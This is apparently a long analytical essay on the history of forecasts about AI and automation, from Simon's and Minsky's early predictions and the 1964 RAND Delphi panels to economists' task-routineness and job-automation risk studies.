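When a philosopher wrote to ask for the source of the chess forecast, Simon answered that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He had a case if one ignores the predicted dates, since by then a computer had won at chess, and in 1996 a program had proved an algebraic conjecture from the 1930s.

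In his other famous prediction, from 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser gives the surrounding passage, in which Simon distinguishes what machines could do from what they would do. Simon expected employers to give machines the jobs where their lead over people was largest and leave people the jobs where it was smallest. He thought people would keep their advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, operating equipment such as earth movers, some kinds of open-ended problem solving, and face-to-face services.

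By 1980 machines were far from able to do "any work", so Simon's date was badly wrong. His predicted order of automation has held up much better. In 2026 people still do most rough manual work and most face-to-face services, though AI has made large inroads into open-ended problem solving. Simon resembles the invented Forecaster A, who put three robot skills in the right order but dated all of them too early. He did not make the mistake of assuming that digging a trench would be easy to automate because labourers find it easy.

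### Lizards, lifetimes and a magazine article

The British mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecasts of machine intelligence several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his guess for an "ultraintelligent machine" was 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

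In 1962, Good argued that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were spent in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts at all. Getting from there to a baby, and from a baby to Newton, should take comparatively little extra work. Moravec made the same argument a quarter of a century later. Good thought nearly all of the difficulty lay in matching what animals can do, but he was still far too optimistic about when engineers would overcome it.

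In 1961, aged 33, Marvin Minsky wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any had. In 1967 he predicted that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was wrong by the mid-1990s. The passage lists games, abstract mathematics and ordinary language as beginnings, and contains no claim about physical manipulation or vision.

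Minsky underrated the difficulty of a perceptual task at a panel discussion in 1961. He offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. He doubted that the same machine with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 Samsung phone does arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, replied to Minsky that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky gave no date, so nobody can score the bet.

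In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and have a fight, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself.

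Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 called the quotation "made up". Other evidence supports him. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place. Muehlhauser does not clear Minsky entirely, because people misremember their old opinions and the earliest source he found for Minsky's more cautious view is from 1981.

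Darrach's quotation is the least reliable of these, but it best fits the usual account because it implies that greasing a car is no harder than reading Shakespeare.

### Seeing and translating on a timetable

At the panel where Minsky offered his bet, Claude Shannon described the difficulty better than most people do in hindsight. He said that long numerical calculations are easy for computers, while pattern recognition, judgement and insight are unusually hard. A machine can imitate any process that someone describes exactly and fully, he argued, but nobody could describe the brain that way. Shannon, one of the four men who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, was making the argument from codification five years before Polanyi's book.

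Shannon also suggested that recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which groups of components perform each function together and no single component has a job that anyone can state. This fairly describes a neural network. In 1963 he added that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, unless neurophysiology produced a breakthrough. He was right about the two decades, but the results, when they came, came more from data and faster chips than from neurophysiology.

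Most of the people who thought that seeing and translating were easy had just started work on them. In July 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a plan for a "Summer Vision Project" to occupy the laboratory's summer workers. By the end of July their program was to pick out balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background, and in August they would move on to objects like tools and cups. The final goal was a program that named the objects it saw. The plan was narrower than the story often told about it, in which a professor asks one undergraduate to solve vision over the summer, but it still allowed a few months for something that took decades.

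In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown side, said that machines might well be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. Twelve years later an official committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The American government then cancelled its funding for machine translation.

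These two forecasts can stand next to Simon's on chess, because each comes with something like a task and a date.

| Task | Forecast date | Actual date | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 |
| Naming everyday objects in pictures | 1966 | About 2012 | About 46 |
| Translating between major languages | 1959 | Late 2010s | Nearly 60 |

The two tasks that are harder to codify arrived much later relative to their forecasts than chess did. This supports the claim that forecasters underrated the difficulty of such tasks in particular, but it rests on only three cases. The choice of dates also favors the claim. Papert asked for recognition of cups on a table, which programs could do before they could name objects in arbitrary photographs, and rough translations were useful well before good ones were available. Dating machine translation from the free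 web services of the 2000s reduces its forecast error to 45 or 50 years.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest another way to explain such differences. Some goals need only what they call grind, meaning that more work and resources reliably bring the goal nearer. Project managers can estimate quite well when such goals will be met. Other goals need an insight that nobody has had yet. The 2014 paper used proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, as an example of a goal that nobody could date. Chess was mostly grind once programmers had the basic search method, because each generation of chips let programs search further ahead. Vision and translation needed a different method as well as better chips.

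Early vision research needed new ideas and also had to codify a skill, which are separate problems. A forecaster in 1966 could have asked whether anyone had a method that would improve simply with more of some resource. Such a method existed for chess but not for vision, which would have been a good reason to refuse to give a date for vision.

### What the critics got right

Critics of early AI also made claims that can be checked, so they should be judged in the same way as the optimists. One of the first critics was the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued in 1961 that computers cannot have intuition, and that translation requires it because the elements of two languages do not match one to one. Muehlhauser found little argument for the claim that computers cannot have intuition beyond a misuse of Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, and stopped reading the book after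 four chapters. Taube had identified a real difficulty in translation, but he gave no good reason to think that computers would never overcome it.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, MIT's first full-time researcher on machine translation, had a much better argument. In a 1960 survey he gave the example of a child who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." People see at once that "pen" means a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, which neither grammar nor a dictionary tells them. Bar-Hillel concluded that no existing or imaginable program could choose the right meaning. He thought a program would need a universal encyclopedia to do so, and that the idea of giving a machine one was not worth discussing.

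Bar-Hillel was right about the programs he had in mind, because the facts that a reader might need are practically endless and no one has ever written them all down as rules. Shannon similarly wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would require some notion of meaning, and that this was a formidable step. Bar-Hillel's practical advice was also good. He wanted machines to produce drafts for people to correct, which is how many professional translators later came to work.

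He did not imagine that a system might learn the contents of the encyclopedia without anyone writing it. A language model learns to predict words across an enormous amount of text, and in doing so it also learns the sizes, uses and locations of things. Current models usually get his sentence right. The sentence has become a poor test, because people have discussed it in print for over sixty years and the models have trained on some of those discussions. But the models also handle new sentences of the same kind.

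The best-known critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, whose report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* came out in 1965. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with several good predictions. He saw a cycle of early success, grand claims and then unexpected difficulty, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to fade in the same way. He thought that ambiguous language would be too hard for the programs of the day, that people rely on context, and that they recognise objects by processes they aren't aware of. Muehlhauser expected to dislike the report but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about 1960s methods, for roughly the right reasons.

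Dreyfus went too far in his conclusion. He wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata". By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues observe, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages at least understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus himself had already lost at chess to an MIT program called Mac Hack in 1967.

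Dreyfus's defenders and critics disagree partly about what he meant. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when the rest of his report makes clear that he meant a digital computer running the rule-based programs of the time. On that reading, his argument mostly holds. Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus claimed in the 1965 text that progress itself had a limit, whatever he said afterwards. The distinction matters because a neural network on ordinary chips runs on a digital computer that carries out every step exactly, yet nobody has stated the rule by which the network recognises a cup.

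In 1972 Dreyfus expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. One of its main targets was the assumption that everything a person knows can be written as explicit rules. Engineers tested that assumption commercially in the 1980s, when they built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. Some of these systems made money. Muehlhauser cites a program at Digital Equipment Corporation that configured customers' orders and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Others failed on cases their writers had not foreseen. Engineers could codify some expert judgement, but only for narrow problems.

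The book also argued that intelligence depends on having a body and a place in human life. The table lists this claim with the other "cannot" claims.

| Claim | What happened | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no program can work out which "pen" holds the box | Language models usually can | Training on text |
| Taube, 1961: translation needs intuition, which computers lack | Good translation between major languages by the late 2010s | Training on translated sentences |
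| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers may be near their limit | World chess champion beaten in 1997 | Fast search |
| Dreyfus, 1972: intelligence needs a body | AI solves research problems in mathematics without one | Training on text, then practice with checked answers |

Programmed rules overturned only one of these claims, the one about chess, where the game's rules were complete from the start. The critics judged well what programmers could write down, but they misjudged whether machines would always depend on it.

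They had some warning in 1962, when Bernard Widrow of Stanford described a machine made of six artificial neurons with a total of 102 adjustable weights. The machine learned to sort patterns even though bad soldering and other faults had left a quarter of the weights unable to adapt. His next machine was to have 1,500 weights, and he looked forward to a computer that people would teach by example instead of programming.

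In *AI* (1988), a column for a manufacturing magazine, the roboticist Rodney Brooks used Widrow's forecast as a warning, writing that a distinguished Stanford professor had once predicted the end of programming by 1963. He also cited a 1949 book in which Edmund Berkeley imagined machines as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Rereading the column in 2025, Brooks found that Widrow had promised less in his paper than he remembered, and admitted overstating it. He also granted that machines can now do the work of stenographers and translators, and that programs can write programs. He still thinks the old forecasts were unjustified at the time, because the systems that fulfilled them needed more than a billion times as many weights as Widrow proposed, and decades of work by thousands of people.

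In 1962, nobody, including the critics, had grounds to predict that Widrow's method would work on that scale or to rule it out.

### Polls and collections

The earliest poll of the field dates from 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read lower percentages off Michie's graph, giving them as 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. Those add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If 60 people answered, 19 and 25 of them would make up the 32% and 42% that Muehlhauser reports.

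Most specialists were far more cautious than *Life* had suggested two years earlier. About three-quarters thought human-level machines were more than twenty years away. The 27% who expected them by 1992 were wrong, but the other forecasts are hard to score because it is unclear which tasks a machine must do to reach "adult human level". Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) used better questions in a second study, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They described hypothetical AI products and asked experts when each would reach the prototype stage and when it would be sold commercially. They described machines as "still remote" from human thought.

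By 2006, opinion had become more pessimistic. At a conference that year for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of the 123 votes were for more than 50 years and another 41% were for never. Neither answer can be confirmed before 2056, but the votes suggest that the profession is not always too optimistic.

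The largest collection of individual forecasts comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). A literature search done for the paper found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which implied a date for human-level machines. Over a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts', and concluded that nobody was an expert on when AI would arrive.

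The second finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. The closest column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That label covered experts who gave no reasons, and apparently also non-experts who relied on what experts had said. It applied to 62 predictions, exactly the number that the paper had attributed to experts, and the other 33 matched the number it had attributed to non-experts. Good, Moravec, Brooks and two others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column, but Armstrong and colleagues had already repeated the result in their 2014 paper.

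Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictors' occupations. Here "AGI" refers to people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match humans in all areas.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
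| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions differ a lot, and the people most committed to building the AI in question expected it soonest. Perhaps they know more, or perhaps people who expect success soon are more likely to take up the work. The data are too limited to show which explanation is right, and they don't show that any group was more accurate.

Muehlhauser reviewed 65 forecasts from a trimmed version of the collection and found that most came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The searchers found only three forecasts published between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI, two of them by Moravec. This scarcity conflicts with the idea that researchers have promised such machines "in twenty years" in every decade since the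 1950s. Muehlhauser thinks the field had learned from its early failures and that the 1980s boom was about selling expert systems. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel where senior researchers warned their colleagues against overpromising.

Some of the entries themselves are also doubtful. Grace gives the example of Brad Darrach, a journalist from *Life*, who was wrongly listed under "expert authority". His entry was based on a quotation that its supposed author disowned.

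A deeper problem is that all 95 forecasts concern a single event. Nobody in 2012 thought it had happened, so every date that had passed was too early, and no future date could yet be shown to be too late. Even if half the forecasters were due to be early and half late, the only errors visible in 2012 would have been early ones. Testing whether errors run in one direction requires forecasts of many separate tasks, including some that machines have already achieved.

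This is worse because some forecasts are more likely to be recorded and remembered than others. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers contain no predictions about how fast the field would move. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Readers remember the researchers who were confident and wrong, and lists of predictions leave out remarks such as Pierce's that he did not know what would happen.

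### Six panels in 1964

One study from the period avoids many of these faults, because it asked experts about a long list of developments and published all the answers. In 1963 and early 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, tried out a method called Delphi, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and the reasons for unusual ones, and then answer again. The method is meant to keep the most outspoken person from deciding the result. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six panels on subjects from space travel to weapons. In all, 82 people took part, but a panel returned only 14 or 15 questionnaires per round on average.

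The automation panel put dates on 25 developments, which the report lists in order of the median date. Five of them deal with skills that are hard to codify:

| Place in the panel's order | Development | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | Automatic translation with correct grammar | Late 2010s |
| 14th | Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | No agreed date |
| 16th | Widespread robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | Not yet for housework |
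| 18th | A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | Probably mid-2020s |
| 21st | Automated highways and car autopilots | Early 2020s, in some cities |

The panel expected robot servants to become common before any machine did brilliantly on a printed IQ test, but the reverse has happened. Household robots are only now reaching their first customers, while a system that solves every Putnam problem would have little trouble with an IQ test, though nobody has a sound way to convert a machine's answers into a human score. The panel also wrongly expected robot servants to arrive before self-driving cars.

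The wording leaves some room for doubt. Remote-controlled machines have inspected sewers for decades, so part of the robot forecast came true, and "widespread use" refers to deployment, which usually lags behind capability. Small changes in wording could also change the panels' answers considerably. When Gordon and Helmer asked another panel about drugs that control personality, the median date went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 as they clarified the question, though the panel's membership also changed slightly.

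Like robots, machine translation seems to have been forecast too early. The science panel placed automated translators ahead of reliable weather forecasts, for which its first median date was 1975. A typical panellist therefore appears to have expected machine translation by the mid-1970s, some forty years too soon. Yet Gordon (2016), who helped to run the study, counts translation in *The Delphi Method* among the forecasts that were "on target". So does Bauman (2020) in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective. Both judge the forecast by whether the technology exists now, not by whether it arrived on time. Almost any forecast of a possible technology will eventually meet that standard.

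People who grade their own forecasts tend to be generous, as Simon was. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009 and commissioned reviews that found 102 out of 108 correct in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers, who rated 42% of them true or weakly true, even with two extra years allowed for them to come true. That is a respectable score for specific forecasts made ten years ahead, but it is less than half the rate in Kurzweil's first review.

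Gordon's list of misses is more useful than his list of hits because it is a comparison group. The 1964 panels were also too optimistic about fusion power, general immunisation against disease, control of the weather and a crewed landing on Mars. None of these forecasts failed because people have skills that they can't put into words. If the same method made experts too hopeful about both fusion and translation, much of the error in the automation forecasts may be ordinary optimism about technology. General optimism cannot explain why the panel gave robots an earlier date than the IQ test.

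Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright had eight independent experts assess the list, using a method that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found sound enough that it saw little value in repeating the work. The experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and on time, but the figure was about 80% in computing and communications, the best of any field. Forecasters of the 1960s could evidently do well at predicting how fast and cheap computers would become and what people would use them for. They did worse at predicting when a machine would see, translate or clean a house, questions for which they had no trend to extend.

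## Economists' lists of tasks that computers could not do

Papert and Dostert underestimated how hard tacit skills would be to automate. From 2003 a group of labour economists built a theory around those skills, and many readers concluded that workers who relied on them were safe from computers. The economists wanted to explain wages and seldom gave dates, but people soon used their lists of hard tasks as forecasts. Machines have since learned several of those tasks, so people who relied on the lists underestimated computers, whereas the early AI researchers had overestimated them.

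### Routine and nonroutine work

In the 1990s economists knew that firms with more computers also employed more graduates, but they disagreed about why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane tried to explain it by analysing the tasks that people do at work. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a piece of work that produces output, and a skill as a worker's ability to perform tasks.

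A task is routine, in their sense, if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. It is nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. This differs from everyday usage. Driving the same road every morning is routine to a commuter but nonroutine here, and multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is the reverse. A second distinction, between manual work and work with information, gives four cells:

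| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing |
| Expected effect of computers | Replace workers | Make workers more productive |
| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning buildings, truck driving |
| Expected effect of computers | Replace workers | Little either way |

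A short equation gives the economics behind the table, where β is a number between 0 and 1:

Output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

Routine labour and computers are added together, so a firm can swap one for the other. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so cheap computers make that labour more valuable. Suppose β is 0.5 and the firm uses 100 units of nonroutine labour and a combined 100 units of routine labour and computing. Output is 100, and one more unit of nonroutine labour adds about 0.5. If the firm buys another 100 units of computing, output rises to about 141, and one more unit of nonroutine labour now adds about 0.7.

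To test this, Autor and his co-authors combined official descriptions of each occupation with records of how many Americans worked in it. They scaled the scores for each kind of task to average 50 in 1960.

| Kind of task | 1960 | 1980 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | 50 | 53.2 | 58.7 |
| Nonroutine interactive | 50 | 53.3 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | 50 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | 50 | 53.8 | 49.2 |
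| Nonroutine manual | 50 | 44.4 | 41.3 |

After 1980 routine work declined and analytic work grew, as the theory implied, and the shift was largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. But the biggest fall over the whole period was in nonroutine manual work, which computers were not expected to replace. Most of that fall came before 1980, and about three-quarters of the fall in the 1960s came from employment moving between industries, so the decline of a kind of work was already a poor guide to whether machines could do it.

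The theory did well as an account of the years 1960 to 1998, but it was never quite a forecast. The 2003 paper gave no dates, and it hedged its claims about computers with "at present" and "(yet)". A footnote mentions that engineers were developing neural networks, but that these had played little part in the computer revolution until then.

Two of its examples of nonroutine work were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque. The second was already out of date, because in 1998 Yann LeCun and three colleagues had described a neural network that was reading several million cheques a day for banks. The network had learned from examples, so it did not matter that nobody could state the rules for reading handwriting.

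Picking goods is another example of how much depends on the description of a task. The 2003 table lists "picking or sorting" as routine. Yet EdSurge's *What Robots Can Teach Us About Being Human* (2018) quotes Autor as saying that there was "no cost-effective robotic facsimile" for the people who pick goods in Amazon's warehouses, because the job demands too much flexibility, object recognition and dexterity. The two statements are compatible if the table refers to identical parts on a conveyor and Autor was referring to a bin of toys, books and shampoo. Robots now do the harder version commercially too, but it took them much longer, and the table cannot show that difference.

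### The left turn

Two of the three economists, Levy and Murnane (2004), turned the theory into career advice in *The New Division of Labor*. They told readers to prepare for work that involves "expert thinking", which means solving problems that have no routine solution, or "complex communication", which means conveying a particular interpretation of information, as a teacher or a salesperson does.

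Levy and Murnane knew the record of failed predictions well. Their book opens with a 1964 memorandum that warned President Johnson of mass unemployment from computers. A computer had already played a good game of chess, and Levy and Murnane thought it had been natural to assume that machines would soon be able to cross a crowded room and take an apple from a bowl of fruit, as a four-year-old can. Forty years later, nobody had solved that problem. They thought Herbert Simon's 1960 essay was the best forecast, because it predicted a shift towards face-to-face work instead of mass unemployment.

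In *Race Against the Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2011) describe how Levy and Murnane arranged tasks along a spectrum. Arithmetic was at one end because its rules are known, and driving a truck in traffic was at the other because the driver handles a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations. Cameras and other sensors could record much of that stream, but a programmer would still have to specify how the computer should respond.

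Levy and Murnane's example was the left turn, which takes a car across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right. The driver has to judge the gap, the speed of the nearest car, whether that car is about to slow down, whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb and how well the tyres will grip. These factors interact, so a rule about the gap depends on all the others. With only ten factors and five levels of each, a programmer would face 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. Levy and Murnane wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that drivers follow.

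Six years later Google announced that it had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves, and the left turn became a standard example of a failed prediction. Nobody has written out the rules for the turn even now, but it was wrong to infer that people would therefore keep doing the task.

Levy and Murnane also made the bolder prediction that the boundary between human and computer work would keep moving in one direction, making expert thinking and complex communication ever more important. This held for nearly two decades, but it looks much weaker now that AI systems solve open problems in mathematics.

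### Seventy labels and 702 occupations

In September 2013 an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford took the driverless Priuses as evidence that the old classification had expired. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that computers could now take over nonroutine tasks wherever enough data existed, and set out to estimate which jobs this put at risk. They did so in six steps:

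1. They took 702 occupations from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each job involves.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and otherwise a 0. They gave 37 occupations a 1.
3. They described every occupation by nine O\*NET scores. Three concern perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).
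4. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled cases how likely a new case is to deserve a 1.
5. They ran it on all 702 occupations.
6. They counted the workers in occupations that scored above 0.7, which they called high risk.

The high-risk occupations held 47% of American workers. Another 19% were at medium risk and 33% at low risk, meaning a score below 0.3.

The classifier first gives each occupation a number, f, which is similar for occupations with similar features. It then converts f into a probability:

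Probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

Drivers of heavy trucks scored 0.79, which corresponds to an f of about 1.3. Writers and authors scored 0.038, an f of about −3.2.

Frey and Osborne tested their method 100 times by training a classifier on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the rest. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the classifier gave the first a higher probability of automation about 89% of the time. That is a good result, but it measures agreement with the people who chose the labels. If they shared a mistaken belief about which jobs machines could do, the classifier would learn the mistake and score just as well. Its predictions also differed from some labels. It gave waiters, labelled not automatable, a probability of 0.94, and surveyors, labelled automatable, 0.38. Frey and Osborne thought such differences were likely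 to be corrections of labelling errors.

Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation became famous as a stronger claim than they had made. They wrote that the jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many would disappear. MIT's *The Work of the Future* describes a widely cited study, apparently this one, as projecting that robots or AI could soon do nearly half of all jobs in industrialised countries, although the original figure covered only the United States. Nobody can give the estimate a Brier score because it has no firm date, but one can still compare its ranking of occupations with the order in which capabilities arrived.

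Other economists objected to treating all jobs in an occupation as alike. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks. People with the same job title did quite different work, and most had some tasks that looked hard to automate. The three economists estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk, compared with the earlier estimate of 47%.

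### Which bottlenecks have held

Frey and Osborne kept the 2003 equation but changed which work they counted as protected from automation. In their version, only three "engineering bottlenecks" kept computers from doing almost any task.

Of the bottlenecks to automation that Frey and Osborne listed in "The Future of Employment" (2013), perception and manipulation has held up best. They pointed to cluttered homes, irregular objects and the difficulty of recovering when a robot drops something, and thought engineers were unlikely to solve all these problems within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, robots still have trouble with laundry and furniture. They have improved mainly where a firm can control the surroundings, as Frey and Osborne also expected. Their example was Kiva, whose warehouse robots navigated by reading bar codes stuck to the floor.

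Creative intelligence is no longer the barrier that Frey and Osborne described. Programs could already produce new things, they argued, but it was hard to state what makes a new thing valuable clearly enough to encode it. Trained systems got around this by learning from books, pictures and songs that people had made. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians a 0.047 probability of computerisation, partly because their job includes "developing new principles", and AI now does some of that work.

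Computers have overcome only part of the social intelligence bottleneck. Frey and Osborne cited the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which programs had always failed to pass as people in typed conversation, to show how hard social intelligence was for computers. They attributed the failures to the difficulty of articulating the common sense that people have. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges type to a person and a language model at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a persona. Looking after a frail patient still requires physical work as well as conversation, so the first bottleneck protects that job from automation.

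The classifier, however, did not treat the three as equals. High-risk jobs averaged 36 for manual dexterity and low-risk jobs only 22, so jobs that needed more dexterity tended to look less safe. For originality the averages were 32 and 51. The individual scores look odd beside the text about clumsy robots:

| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 |
|---|---|
| Sewing by hand | 0.99 |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 |
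| Manicurists | 0.95 |
| Roofers | 0.90 |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 |
| Application developers | 0.042 |

The labels probably explain this. The group thought machines could do 37 of the occupations, including dishwashing, sheet-metal work and operating a sewing machine, and gave most of the professions a 0. The classifier could learn from these labels that manual work was at risk and professional work was safe. Frey and Osborne accordingly predicted a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a plateau, and then a second wave once engineers had dealt with creativity and social skill, but the automation of creative work began before any such plateau.

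Levy and Murnane disagreed with Frey and Osborne about manual work in the same year. Their summary of their report *Dancing with Robots* (2013) listed personal care, food preparation and cleaning buildings as easy for people and hard for computers. Frey and Osborne put the probability of computerisation at 0.74 for personal care aides, 0.96 for restaurant cooks and 0.66 for janitors. So far Levy and Murnane's older theory has done better on these jobs. Neither pair did well on creative work, since Levy and Murnane also expected people to keep the work of solving unstructured problems.

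The economists therefore erred in both directions. Frey and Osborne underestimated what machines could do in creative work and, unless robots improve quickly by 2033, overestimated what they could do in kitchen work and roofing.

### How the ranking changed with the method

In 2018 Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock asked the narrower question of whether a task suits machine learning. A suitable task has, for instance, clear inputs and outputs, plenty of digital examples and quick feedback. Raters recruited online answered questions about such criteria, and the researchers used the answers to score more than 18,000 tasks in 964 occupations. Nearly every occupation contained some suitable tasks, but hardly any contained only suitable tasks. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored near the top and massage therapists at the bottom.

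Five years later, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock used ratings by people and by GPT-4 to judge which tasks were exposed to language models. They counted a task as exposed if a model, or software built around one, would at least halve the time needed to do it without lowering the quality. About 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

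Two occupations show how far the ratings moved.

| Method | Writers and authors | Animal scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Routine or nonroutine, 2003 | Nonroutine, so computers help them | Nonroutine, so computers help them |
| Probability of automation, 2013 | 0.038 | 0.061 |
| Suitability for machine learning, 2018 | In neither the top five nor the bottom five | Among the five lowest |
| Exposure to language models, 2023 | 82.5% | 77.8% |

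The 2003 entries follow from the examples of legal writing and hypothesis testing. The 2023 figures are human ratings that count a task as half if the model would need extra software to do it. Counting those tasks in full brings writers to 100%. In ten years, writers went from the safest fifth of occupations to among the most exposed.

The columns measure different things. The 2013 number is the chance that machines can do the whole job, while the 2023 number is the share of tasks that a person could do faster with help. A writer could therefore be fully exposed by the 2023 measure and still keep their job. The methods also rank occupations differently. Animal scientists moved from one end of the ranking to the other in five years, although their work changed little.

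Frey and Osborne had also separated authors from technical writers, whom they labelled automatable and who scored 0.89. A manual seemed easier to codify than a novel, but language models learned to write both from the same body of text at about the same time, so the distinction made little difference.

The 2003 paper put truck drivers in the category where computers would have little effect, but the 2013 paper rated them at high risk of automation. The 2023 method barely covers them because it considers only software that produces text and code. Each ranking reflects the kind of machine the researchers had in mind, which was a programmed computer in 2003, a system trained on large datasets in 2013 and a chatbot in 2023. The 2023 raters already knew what language models could do, so their list partly describes what was already possible.

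### Predicted risk and later employment

In 2021, OECD economists Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez compared estimates of each occupation's automation risk in 2012, derived from Frey and Osborne's labels, with employment growth in 21 countries up to 2019. Employment grew in both groups of occupations, but more slowly in high-risk ones (6%) than in low-risk ones (18%), as the risk estimates would suggest. Countries with higher average risk, however, had faster employment growth.

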